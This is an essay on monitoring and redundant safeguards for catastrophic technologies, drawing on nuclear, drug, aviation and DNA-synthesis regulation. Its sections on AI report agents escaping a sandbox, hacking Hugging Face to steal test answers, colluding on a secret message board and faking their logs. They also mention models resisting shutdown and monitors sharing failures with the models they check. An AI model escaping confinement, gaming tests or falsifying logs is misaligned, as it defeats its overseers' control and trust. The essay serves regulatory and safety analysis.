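The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. They have offices there, walk around the plant without an escort, read the control-room logs and watch maintenance work. The NRC moves them to another site after a few years so that they don't get too close to the staff. It rates each finding by its importance to safety, and a serious one leads to more inspections or, at worst, an order to shut the plant down.

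Inspectors can still miss serious damage. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The plant had resident inspectors, and signs of the leak had been visible for years. The owner later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information about the state of the lid, and the NRC's own review criticised the agency for not following up the signs.

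A resident inspector at an AI company would spend less time walking around and more time reading. She would need access to the logs of tests and internal use, the list of safeguards that staff had turned off, and the meetings where managers decide whether to continue. She would also need the skill to understand them, and regulators could struggle to hire people with that skill because AI companies pay them very well.

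### Reports of side effects

Drug regulators rely on reports because they can't observe every patient. In the United States, a drug company that learns of a serious side effect not listed on the label must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. Doctors and patients can choose to report directly. Officials look for clusters of reports and can then require a warning or a new study, or press for the drug's withdrawal.

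In 1999, a similar system for vaccines revealed a problem with RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in babies. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials. Within a year of its approval, officials had 15 reports of babies with a dangerous blockage of the bowel. They suspended its use in July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000, too low for the trials to have established.

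Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of drug side effects were never reported to the regulator. Officials also often don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't turn the number of reports into a rate. Catastrophic technologies add a further difficulty, because a terrorist who gets useful advice from an AI model won't report it, unlike a patient with a blocked bowel, who wants help.

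### How much a clean record proves

Developers often point to a long period without accidents. Suppose that the chance of an accident in each trial is p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no accident in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on p, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n trials pass without an accident, the chance of an accident per trial is probably below 3/n, because at any higher rate a clean record that long would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996.) A study of 10,000 babies with no injuries therefore shows only that the injury rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without an accident, or about 4.7 million if one accident occurs.

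Operating experience alone would take too long to show that reactors meet the NRC's benchmark for serious core damage, which is a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year. Confirming it would require 30,000 reactor-years without such damage, or more than 300 years for the 95 American reactors.

A popular AI service could get through 3 million conversations in a few minutes, but it would have to show an accident rate far below 1 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, a rate of 1 in a million would mean 1,000 accidents a day. The conversations are also not a fair sample of the dangerous cases, since almost none involve a trained biologist with bad intentions or a model that has found a way out of its test environment. The count should restart whenever the company releases a new version.

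### Learning from near misses

Regulators can learn more from accidents that nearly happened. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the acid leak later occurred, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The plant was running at low power, and the operators worked out the problem in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it still had not when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The operators there took more than two hours to notice, and part of the core melted.

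The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that same year. Its analysts take an event at a plant, list the safeguards that failed and those that still worked, and calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. They call the event a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For the hole in the Davis-Besse lid, they calculated a probability of about 6 in 1,000.

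Suppose an accident requires a leak and the failure of two independent safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. In a combined 1,000 years of operation, several plants have ten leaks and no accidents. By the 3/n rule, the lack of accidents shows only that the accident rate is below 3 in 1,000 per year. Counting the leaks allows a much lower estimate, because the leak rate of 1 in 100 per year multiplied by the two safeguards' failure rates gives 1 in a million per year. This estimate is much too low if one fault can disable both safeguards, so the analysts also have to look for such faults.

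When an AI model escapes from a test environment, investigators can establish which safeguards failed, but they have no data to estimate how often an escape of that kind would lead to a catastrophe. Near misses still help a developer see what to repair and a regulator decide what to ask other developers about.

People have to be willing to report incidents. American pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. A regulator could give developers of catastrophic technologies similar protection for honest mistakes, but not for concealment or recklessness.

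### What AI developers must report

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers that signed the Code of Practice also accept fixed deadlines.

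California's law, SB 53, uses a different term, "critical safety incident". The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments in 2026, and an Illinois law use the same definition, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, set out. There are four kinds of incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
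- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Who receives it | Start |
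|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | In practice, December 2027 |
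| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 also requires the developer to tell an authority that can deal with the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours (text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database). Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). Large developers must submit summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or at another reasonable interval they choose, according to Cal OES's official page for these reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

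The American definition is too narrow for a law meant to give early warning. Three of its four categories apply only after somebody has been hurt or the damage has become enormous, and by then the state would probably already know from the news. If a foreign government stole the weights of a dangerous model but had not yet used them, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under these categories. The EU's Code handles this case better because it requires developers to report stolen weights within five days.

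### The AI incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, so it had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. It had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software around the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

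Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faked logs undermine any monitoring that depends on them, so a regulator should require developers to keep logs where the model can't alter them.

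OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators on 10 August that the company had found three cases in which its models entered the systems of real organisations (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its systems, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Anthropic did not notice its cases until it looked for them, which suggests that regulators should require developers to search for incidents as well as report them.

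California apparently did not require anyone to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Nobody had been injured, so only the incident category for deceptive models could apply. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, also thought the attack arguably fell outside the deception category, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of faked logs became public in late August, after Snow had testified, and it makes deception much easier to argue. It is harder to decide whether the attack showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did, since the harm was limited and far less serious than mass injury. They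 also point out that a report is supposed to produce the information needed to answer this question, which a developer can't easily answer within 15 days.

It is also uncertain whether European rules required a report. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm, and the unreleased model may have fallen outside the Act because it was for research.

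What the public knows therefore depends largely on what OpenAI chose to reveal. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at the company's offices for six days in all, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They could explain what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored a warning, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

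In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert doubted the company's motives (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The lawsuit may reveal some of the missing facts, but much later than a duty to report would have.

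Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever would most change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that harm nobody. They would let officials change what must be reported over time and demand details after a serious event. If a quick report would interfere with handling the problem, the developer could send a short notice first and a fuller report afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise finds that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Broader reporting duties would bring many trivial reports, which could overwhelm a small state office, so the legislature should fund staff to read them.

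### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A longer test of outside monitoring took place at Anthropic that autumn. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because when models improve faster than expected, the developer and its regulator have less time to study the models' hazards.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's access to Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

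METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much is missing.

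METR also compared its evidence with what Anthropic had published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of the time were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

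Describing 1.97 as "less than 2" is accurate, but a reader would hardly guess how close the figure was to 2. Only somebody with access to the private numbers could have pointed this out, which is the best argument for outside monitoring. In May, METR had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

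But all of this required Anthropic's consent, and METR could do nothing about its findings except publish them. Companies have promised to hire outside auditors under a White House accord, but the accord is voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want Congress to make independent audits compulsory. A regulator could also handle secrecy better than METR could. Drug reviewers routinely read and act on trade secrets that they are not allowed to publish. An AI regulator could likewise read the redacted evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors.

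### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know about a problem long before an inspector does. American law has long forbidden nuclear companies to punish workers who report safety concerns, and SB 53 gives similar protection to some people at AI companies. According to CalMatters, the law covers employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who saw something alarming might therefore have no protection under this law.

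A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases can be to judge. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

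The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may reasonably discipline someone who shares secrets without permission, even with a well-meaning outsider. It may also enforce its rules more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without seeing what the researchers sent and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

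SB 53 might not help the researchers much. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to METR. The employee must also reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A better law would name approved outside evaluators as lawful recipients and require them to keep what they receive confidential. Otherwise a company can invite an evaluator in and then punish employees for sharing information with it.

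### Secrecy, privacy and small laboratories

Companies object that monitoring exposes their secrets, some of which the public also has an interest in protecting. A file describing how to make a virus more contagious is dangerous wherever it is stored, and a regulator that collected such files from every laboratory would attract spies. Inspectors should therefore read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for going further and stopping officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, even with the federal agencies that could act on it.

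Monitoring users raises a more serious objection about privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day and 100 of them are real attempts to make a weapon. A filter that catches 99 of these and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations. If the company sent every flagged conversation to the police, it would expose about 1,000 harmless ones for each real attempt. The company should instead review them first and pass on only the few that still look dangerous, while the regulator receives totals and checks how well the filter works. Developers can't monitor use this way if anyone can download the model's weights, because they never see those conversations.

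Hughes doubted that inspectors would find the work they most needed to see. Biological and nanotechnological research can take place in very small facilities, which are much harder to detect than a plant for making nuclear weapons. He considered the idea of a facility "completely irrelevant" to AI, and expected that monitoring would have to spread throughout the world's computer networks. He was wrong about training, which for the most capable models now takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But his view holds for finished models, since somebody who downloads one can run it on rented computers almost anywhere.

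Hughes suggested monitoring equipment, among other measures. He cited a proposal by the biologist George Church to put electronic locators in DNA synthesis machines, program the machines to refuse dangerous sequences and sell them only to approved laboratories. This seems more practical than searching for every small laboratory, and it intrudes on far fewer people, but it fails if somebody can build a machine or buy an old one. Hughes also wanted systems that detect effects, such as the World Health Organization's network for detecting outbreaks. These systems can detect a virus from a hidden laboratory only after it has infected people, but they work even if nobody knew the laboratory existed.

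He did not think that more surveillance always makes people safer. He thought the worst threats come from secret military programmes and from groups hidden in closed societies, where citizens can't complain about a strange pattern of disease. In open societies, unions and civic groups can investigate and raise the alarm. A monitoring law that made scientists afraid to talk to outsiders would weaken this protection, since a small secret laboratory may be discovered only if someone who works there decides to talk.

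## Requiring redundant safety mechanisms

Monitoring can reveal that a safeguard has failed, but preventing an accident then depends on another barrier. At Davis-Besse, acid ate through the lid of the reactor, but a thin steel lining held. Its designers had meant it to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to contain high-pressure water, so the plant escaped a serious leak partly by luck. A regulator can require developers to include a second barrier designed to hold if the first fails.

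Engineers call this redundancy, and they combine it with several related principles.

| Principle | Meaning | In a reactor | In a virus laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | More than one safeguard for the same job | Two diesel generators | Two air filters in a row |
| Diversity | Safeguards of different kinds | One pump that runs on electricity and one that runs on steam | Filters for the air and vaccines for the staff |
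| Separation | Distance or walls between safeguards | Generators in different buildings | Exhaust fans on different power supplies |
| Fail-safe design | A failure leaves the system in a safe state | Control rods that drop into the core when the power fails | Air vents that spring shut when the power fails |
| Inherent safety | The design removes the hazard or makes it much smaller | A core whose reaction slows as it heats up | A virus that can reproduce only in specially altered cells |

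A laboratory with two identical filters has redundancy but no diversity. Marchant and Stevens similarly distinguish physical redundancy, which is spare equipment within one system, from functional redundancy, which is another way to do the job without that system.

Inherent safety is usually the best choice where it is possible. Many early genetic-engineering experiments used a strain of the bacterium E. coli too disabled to survive outside the laboratory, which limited the harm a careless technician could do. But scientists studying how a dangerous virus spreads may need one that can spread, and then have to rely on barriers.

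### The single-failure criterion

American nuclear regulators make redundancy compulsory through the single-failure criterion, which requires a plant to remain safe if any one component fails. The designer starts with an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and usually assumes that the plant has also lost its outside power supply. She then assumes that one pump does not start, and checks whether the remaining equipment can still cool the fuel. Next she assumes that the pump works but a valve sticks, and she repeats the check for each of the other components. If any single failure would leave the fuel without cooling, she has to change the design.

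In practice, a plant that needs one pump installs two. German regulators required more backup because one pump may be out for repairs when another fails, so many German plants that needed two pumps had four.

An inspector can apply this rule without estimating probabilities, which is useful when a technology has no accident record to estimate them from. But the rule ignores reliability, so it would accept two poor pumps and reject a single excellent one. It also depends on the designer foreseeing causes of failure. The American definition counts several failures caused by one event as a single failure, but this helps only if the designer has thought of that event.

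In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, because cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. Operators kept the fuel under water with pumps meant for other purposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later set measurable requirements for separating such cables. A plant could, for example, separate them with a wall that would resist fire for three hours, or with more than 20 feet (6 metres) of clear space plus fire detectors and sprinklers.

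### The effect of a shared cause

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail when needed is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a mistake in shared software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The other 90 per cent remain independent, so the chance that both fail is

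(0.9 × 0.001)² + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00000081 + 0.0001 = 0.00010081

This is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the independent figure, and the shared cause accounts for 99 per cent of it. A third safeguard vulnerable to the same cause makes almost no difference, because it reduces only the first term.

| Safeguards | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
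| Two, with 1% of failures shared | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two, with 10% of failures shared | 1 in 9,900 |
| Three, with 10% of failures shared by all | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, with 10% of failures shared, plus a different kind that fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 990,000 |

The different safeguard in the last row is ten times as likely to fail as each of the others, but adding it cuts the risk a hundredfold, assuming the shared cause of failure doesn't affect it. Requiring a mediocre safeguard that works differently would therefore be better than requiring a third copy of a good one.

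A developer that tests two safeguards separately can learn that each fails about once in 1,000 demands, but not how often they fail together. By the 3/n rule, showing that both fail less than once in a million demands would take about 3 million joint tests without a double failure, which few developers could run. The regulator therefore has to look for shared causes directly, by asking whether the safeguards depend on the same building, power supply, software or maintenance crew.

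### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi power station on Japan's Pacific coast had several sources of electricity for cooling its reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the lines from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres.

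Most of the generators stood in basements, where the water disabled them. Two newer ones, on a higher floor, needed no seawater for cooling and stayed dry, but the flood ruined the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors. It also knocked out the batteries at two of the three reactors that had been running. All three melted down over the following days.

One generator survived together with its panels. It was air-cooled and served Unit 6, which stood on higher ground in another part of the site. Workers used it to cool the fuel in Units 5 and 6, and neither reactor melted down. Both were already shut down for inspection, which made cooling them easier, but the contrast is still good evidence for diversity and separation.

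An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all power. Official guidelines had not required designers to plan for a long blackout, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or generators. Checking what would happen if each generator failed on its own would have shown plenty of spares, so the regulators needed to ask which equipment a single flood could reach.

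Marchant and Stevens argue that redundant safety measures reduced the harm from the accidents at Fukushima, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. This is convincing for Three Mile Island, where the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, but less so for Chernobyl, whose reactor had no full containment building.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners involved MCAS, software Boeing had added to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing up too steeply. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, though it should have had a second source of information.

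Indonesia's transport safety committee investigated the first crash, in October 2018, and published its findings a year later. The sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error during an earlier repair. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The committee listed the reliance on one sensor among the contributing causes.

Aviation regulators expect designers to ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. But Boeing had put an unwanted activation of MCAS in a less serious category because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, so the strictest requirements did not apply. A regulator that demands redundancy only against the worst failures has to check how the developer graded each failure.

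The Federal Aviation Administration approved revised software in November 2020 that compares the two sensors' readings and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. Comparing two readings can show that one is wrong, but not which one. This fail-safe design works because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that extra safeguards can make a system more dangerous. He developed the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents involving American nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites.

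A safeguard can cause an accident. In 1966 a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, which melted some of the fuel. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there as a backup, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could tell whether the cause was a Soviet attack or a broken connection. Sagan pointed out that an accidental nuclear explosion at Thule could have been mistaken for a Soviet attack.

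The same problem arises with guards, because any of them might be a traitor. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief. With 50 guards, the chance that at least one would help is about 5 per cent. With 100, it is nearly 10 per cent.

Backups can also make people less careful. Two guards may each assume that the other is watching, and managers may take bigger risks because they trust the backup. The joints in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had two rubber seals. The night before the 1986 launch, the company that made the boosters advised NASA that if the first seal did not seat properly, the second would, but the cold weather had stiffened both.

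These cases are a good argument against simply counting safeguards, but a weaker argument against using safeguards of different kinds, since Challenger's second seal was a copy of the first in the same joint. A regulator can answer much of the objection by requiring the developer to show that a new safeguard cannot start an accident, and by having all the safeguards tested together in realistic conditions. But with different kinds of safeguards, staff must learn and maintain more kinds of equipment, which may interact in unexpected ways.

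Marchant and Stevens add that too many compulsory safeguards could make a technology unaffordable. They would require a safeguard only if it is effective, necessary and worth its cost, which a third identical safeguard usually would not be.

### Nanotechnology guidelines

The guidelines that would limit nanomachines to artificial power sources came out of a 1999 workshop sponsored by the Foresight Institute (a Californian nonprofit) and a partner organisation. Under the version published in 2000, artificial replicators, which are machines that copy themselves, must not be able to replicate in a natural environment.

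It suggests several built-in safeguards. A machine could depend on one artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins", substances that it needs but cannot find in nature. It could also need broadcast instructions to copy itself, or stop working on a set date. Designers should encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense, which would keep the machines from evolving.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) think that combining broadcast instructions with vitamins (essential materials that a machine cannot make or find in nature) would remove almost any possibility of replication outside a highly artificial setting. The two safeguards work differently, so a mutation that let a machine live on natural materials would not supply the missing instructions. Both are also fail-safe, because a machine stops if it loses its fuel or its signal.

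A later draft of the guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), calls designs with several such layers "inherently safe", but only in comparison with designs that lack them. A designer also has to choose to include the layers, and somebody building a weapon would leave them out. Jacobstein accepts that a determined adversary could defeat most built-in controls, and wants monitoring and active defences as well.

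His better suggestion is to avoid building machines that can replicate by themselves. A factory could use specialised tools that cannot copy themselves, and a tool removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. A regulator could enforce this more easily because it would only have to recognise a forbidden type of machine, not judge the controls in each one.

Safeguards of this kind can still be unpopular. Hughes recalls that environmentalists condemned Monsanto when it considered selling only sterile genetically modified seed. The company wanted to protect its intellectual property, but Hughes thought sterile seed was also the best way to stop modified genes from spreading.

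### Controls on DNA synthesisers

DNA synthesisers, which build DNA to order, have made it much easier to produce a virus from scratch. According to Chyba (2006), in *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, one team took three years to make the polio virus, finishing in 2002. A year later another group made a virus of similar length in two weeks.

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who helped to develop the technology, proposed in the mid-2000s that the machines be sold only to approved buyers, programmed to refuse dangerous sequences, fitted with locators and registered with an international authority. Approval screens the buyers, the software screens their orders, and a locator can help the police to find a stolen machine. Wilson would put these controls in a treaty and have experts review the list of dangerous sequences once or twice a year.

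Church called for stronger controls again in 2024, this time with the biochemist David Baker (Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024)). On 5 November 2026 the United States adopted a policy that includes several of his ideas. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

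The refusal rule is fail-safe, because a machine that gets no answer from the screening system normally prints nothing. But the policy also creates a possible common cause of failure, because one federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, will maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are dangerous. This stops a careless supplier from setting a lower standard, but a mistake in the list could affect every supplier at once. Customer checks help guard against such a mistake because they do not depend on the list.

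The policy's larger weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories. NTI points out that suppliers who serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip it. This helps explain why the industry itself supports binding rules, as *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) observes.

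### Limiting the damage when prevention fails

Marchant and Stevens recommend a further layer they call resilience, the capacity of a system to recover after harm. Besides insurance, recalls and stockpiles, they suggest back-up regulation, in which stricter rules start automatically if light ones fail. The American Clean Air Act works this way for regions that miss its air-quality standards. A biotechnology law could let developers work under light rules until a defined event, such as an escape from a laboratory, triggered stricter ones. Marchant and Stevens admit that lawmakers can seldom predict how a technology will cause trouble, so the trigger would need to be broad. They would also let agencies change course quickly in an emergency, without the usual procedure for a new regulation.

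Redundancy can apply to gene drives, which are genetic changes that scientists design to spread through a wild population, such as the mosquitoes that carry the Zika virus. An engineered organism could carry several safety systems, and scientists could prepare a "reverse drive" to undo the change. Researchers who disagreed about the details of precaution agreed unanimously that gene-drive experiments should combine several strict confinement methods whenever possible.

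A stockpiled vaccine is especially useful because it works no matter which barrier failed. A pandemic can disable the response by closing factories and making doctors ill, so supplies have to be in place beforehand. Japan's nuclear industry apparently had no robots ready to enter the most radioactive parts of Fukushima. According to a study that Marchant and Stevens cite, the industry had worried that owning such robots would make the public think an accident was possible.

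Marchant and Stevens also argue that good resilience reduces the need for precaution. Sagan's warning applies here, since a laboratory that trusts a vaccine may take more risks. Relying on resilience and relaxing precautions is reasonable when people can repair the harm. But before relaxing the rules for a dangerous virus, a regulator should know that the vaccine works and that health services can distribute it in time.

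### A failsafe for AI connected to weapons

Wilson suggests that a treaty require an approved failsafe in every superintelligent AI system with direct or indirect control over weapons. He gives this as an example of a precaution that states would have to take against an extremely bad outcome if the cost was modest. Because the rule includes indirect control, it could cover a system that only recommends targets to an officer.

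The regulator would have to decide what counts as a safe state. A missile launcher is usually safer when it is off, but turning off an air-defence system during an attack could leave a city exposed.

One failsafe would also not meet the single-failure criterion. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, which put one of the bombs through most of the steps of a deliberate release. An engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which worked on the safety of such weapons, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

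An AI system might also interfere with its own failsafe. Marchant and Stevens note that a superintelligent system could resist attempts to turn it off, but they cite research suggesting that it would be less inclined to resist if it were uncertain about its objectives, because it could treat a person's decision to turn it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong. Hughes was sceptical about programming a fixed moral code into a machine that can learn, and expected this to work about as well as moral education does for people. A regulator should therefore require at least one barrier that works whatever the system's objectives are, such as a launch circuit that only a person can close.

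### Layers of protection for AI models

Developers of frontier AI models used many layers of protection in 2026. Some removed hazardous material from the training data, and developers generally trained their models to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs called classifiers checked users' requests and the models' answers. Developers also looked for suspicious patterns of use, limited some abilities to vetted customers, and protected the models' weights from theft. When a model worked as an agent, its developer might confine it to a sandbox, have another model monitor it, or ask a person to approve risky actions.

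Several of these layers are language models, and they may share weaknesses because developers train them on much of the same text and often use one model to write or grade the training examples for another. The monitor may be a copy of the model it checks. If the first model misjudges a request, the second may well misjudge it too.

Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results come from test questions rather than attacks, so they do not measure how often two safeguards would fail together. But they suggest that buying a monitor from another company adds less diversity than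 one might expect.

Suppose two classifiers each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If their failures were independent, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 would get past both. If they shared 30 per cent of their failures, about 1 in 330 would. The actual rate may be even higher, because attackers look for requests that safeguards miss.

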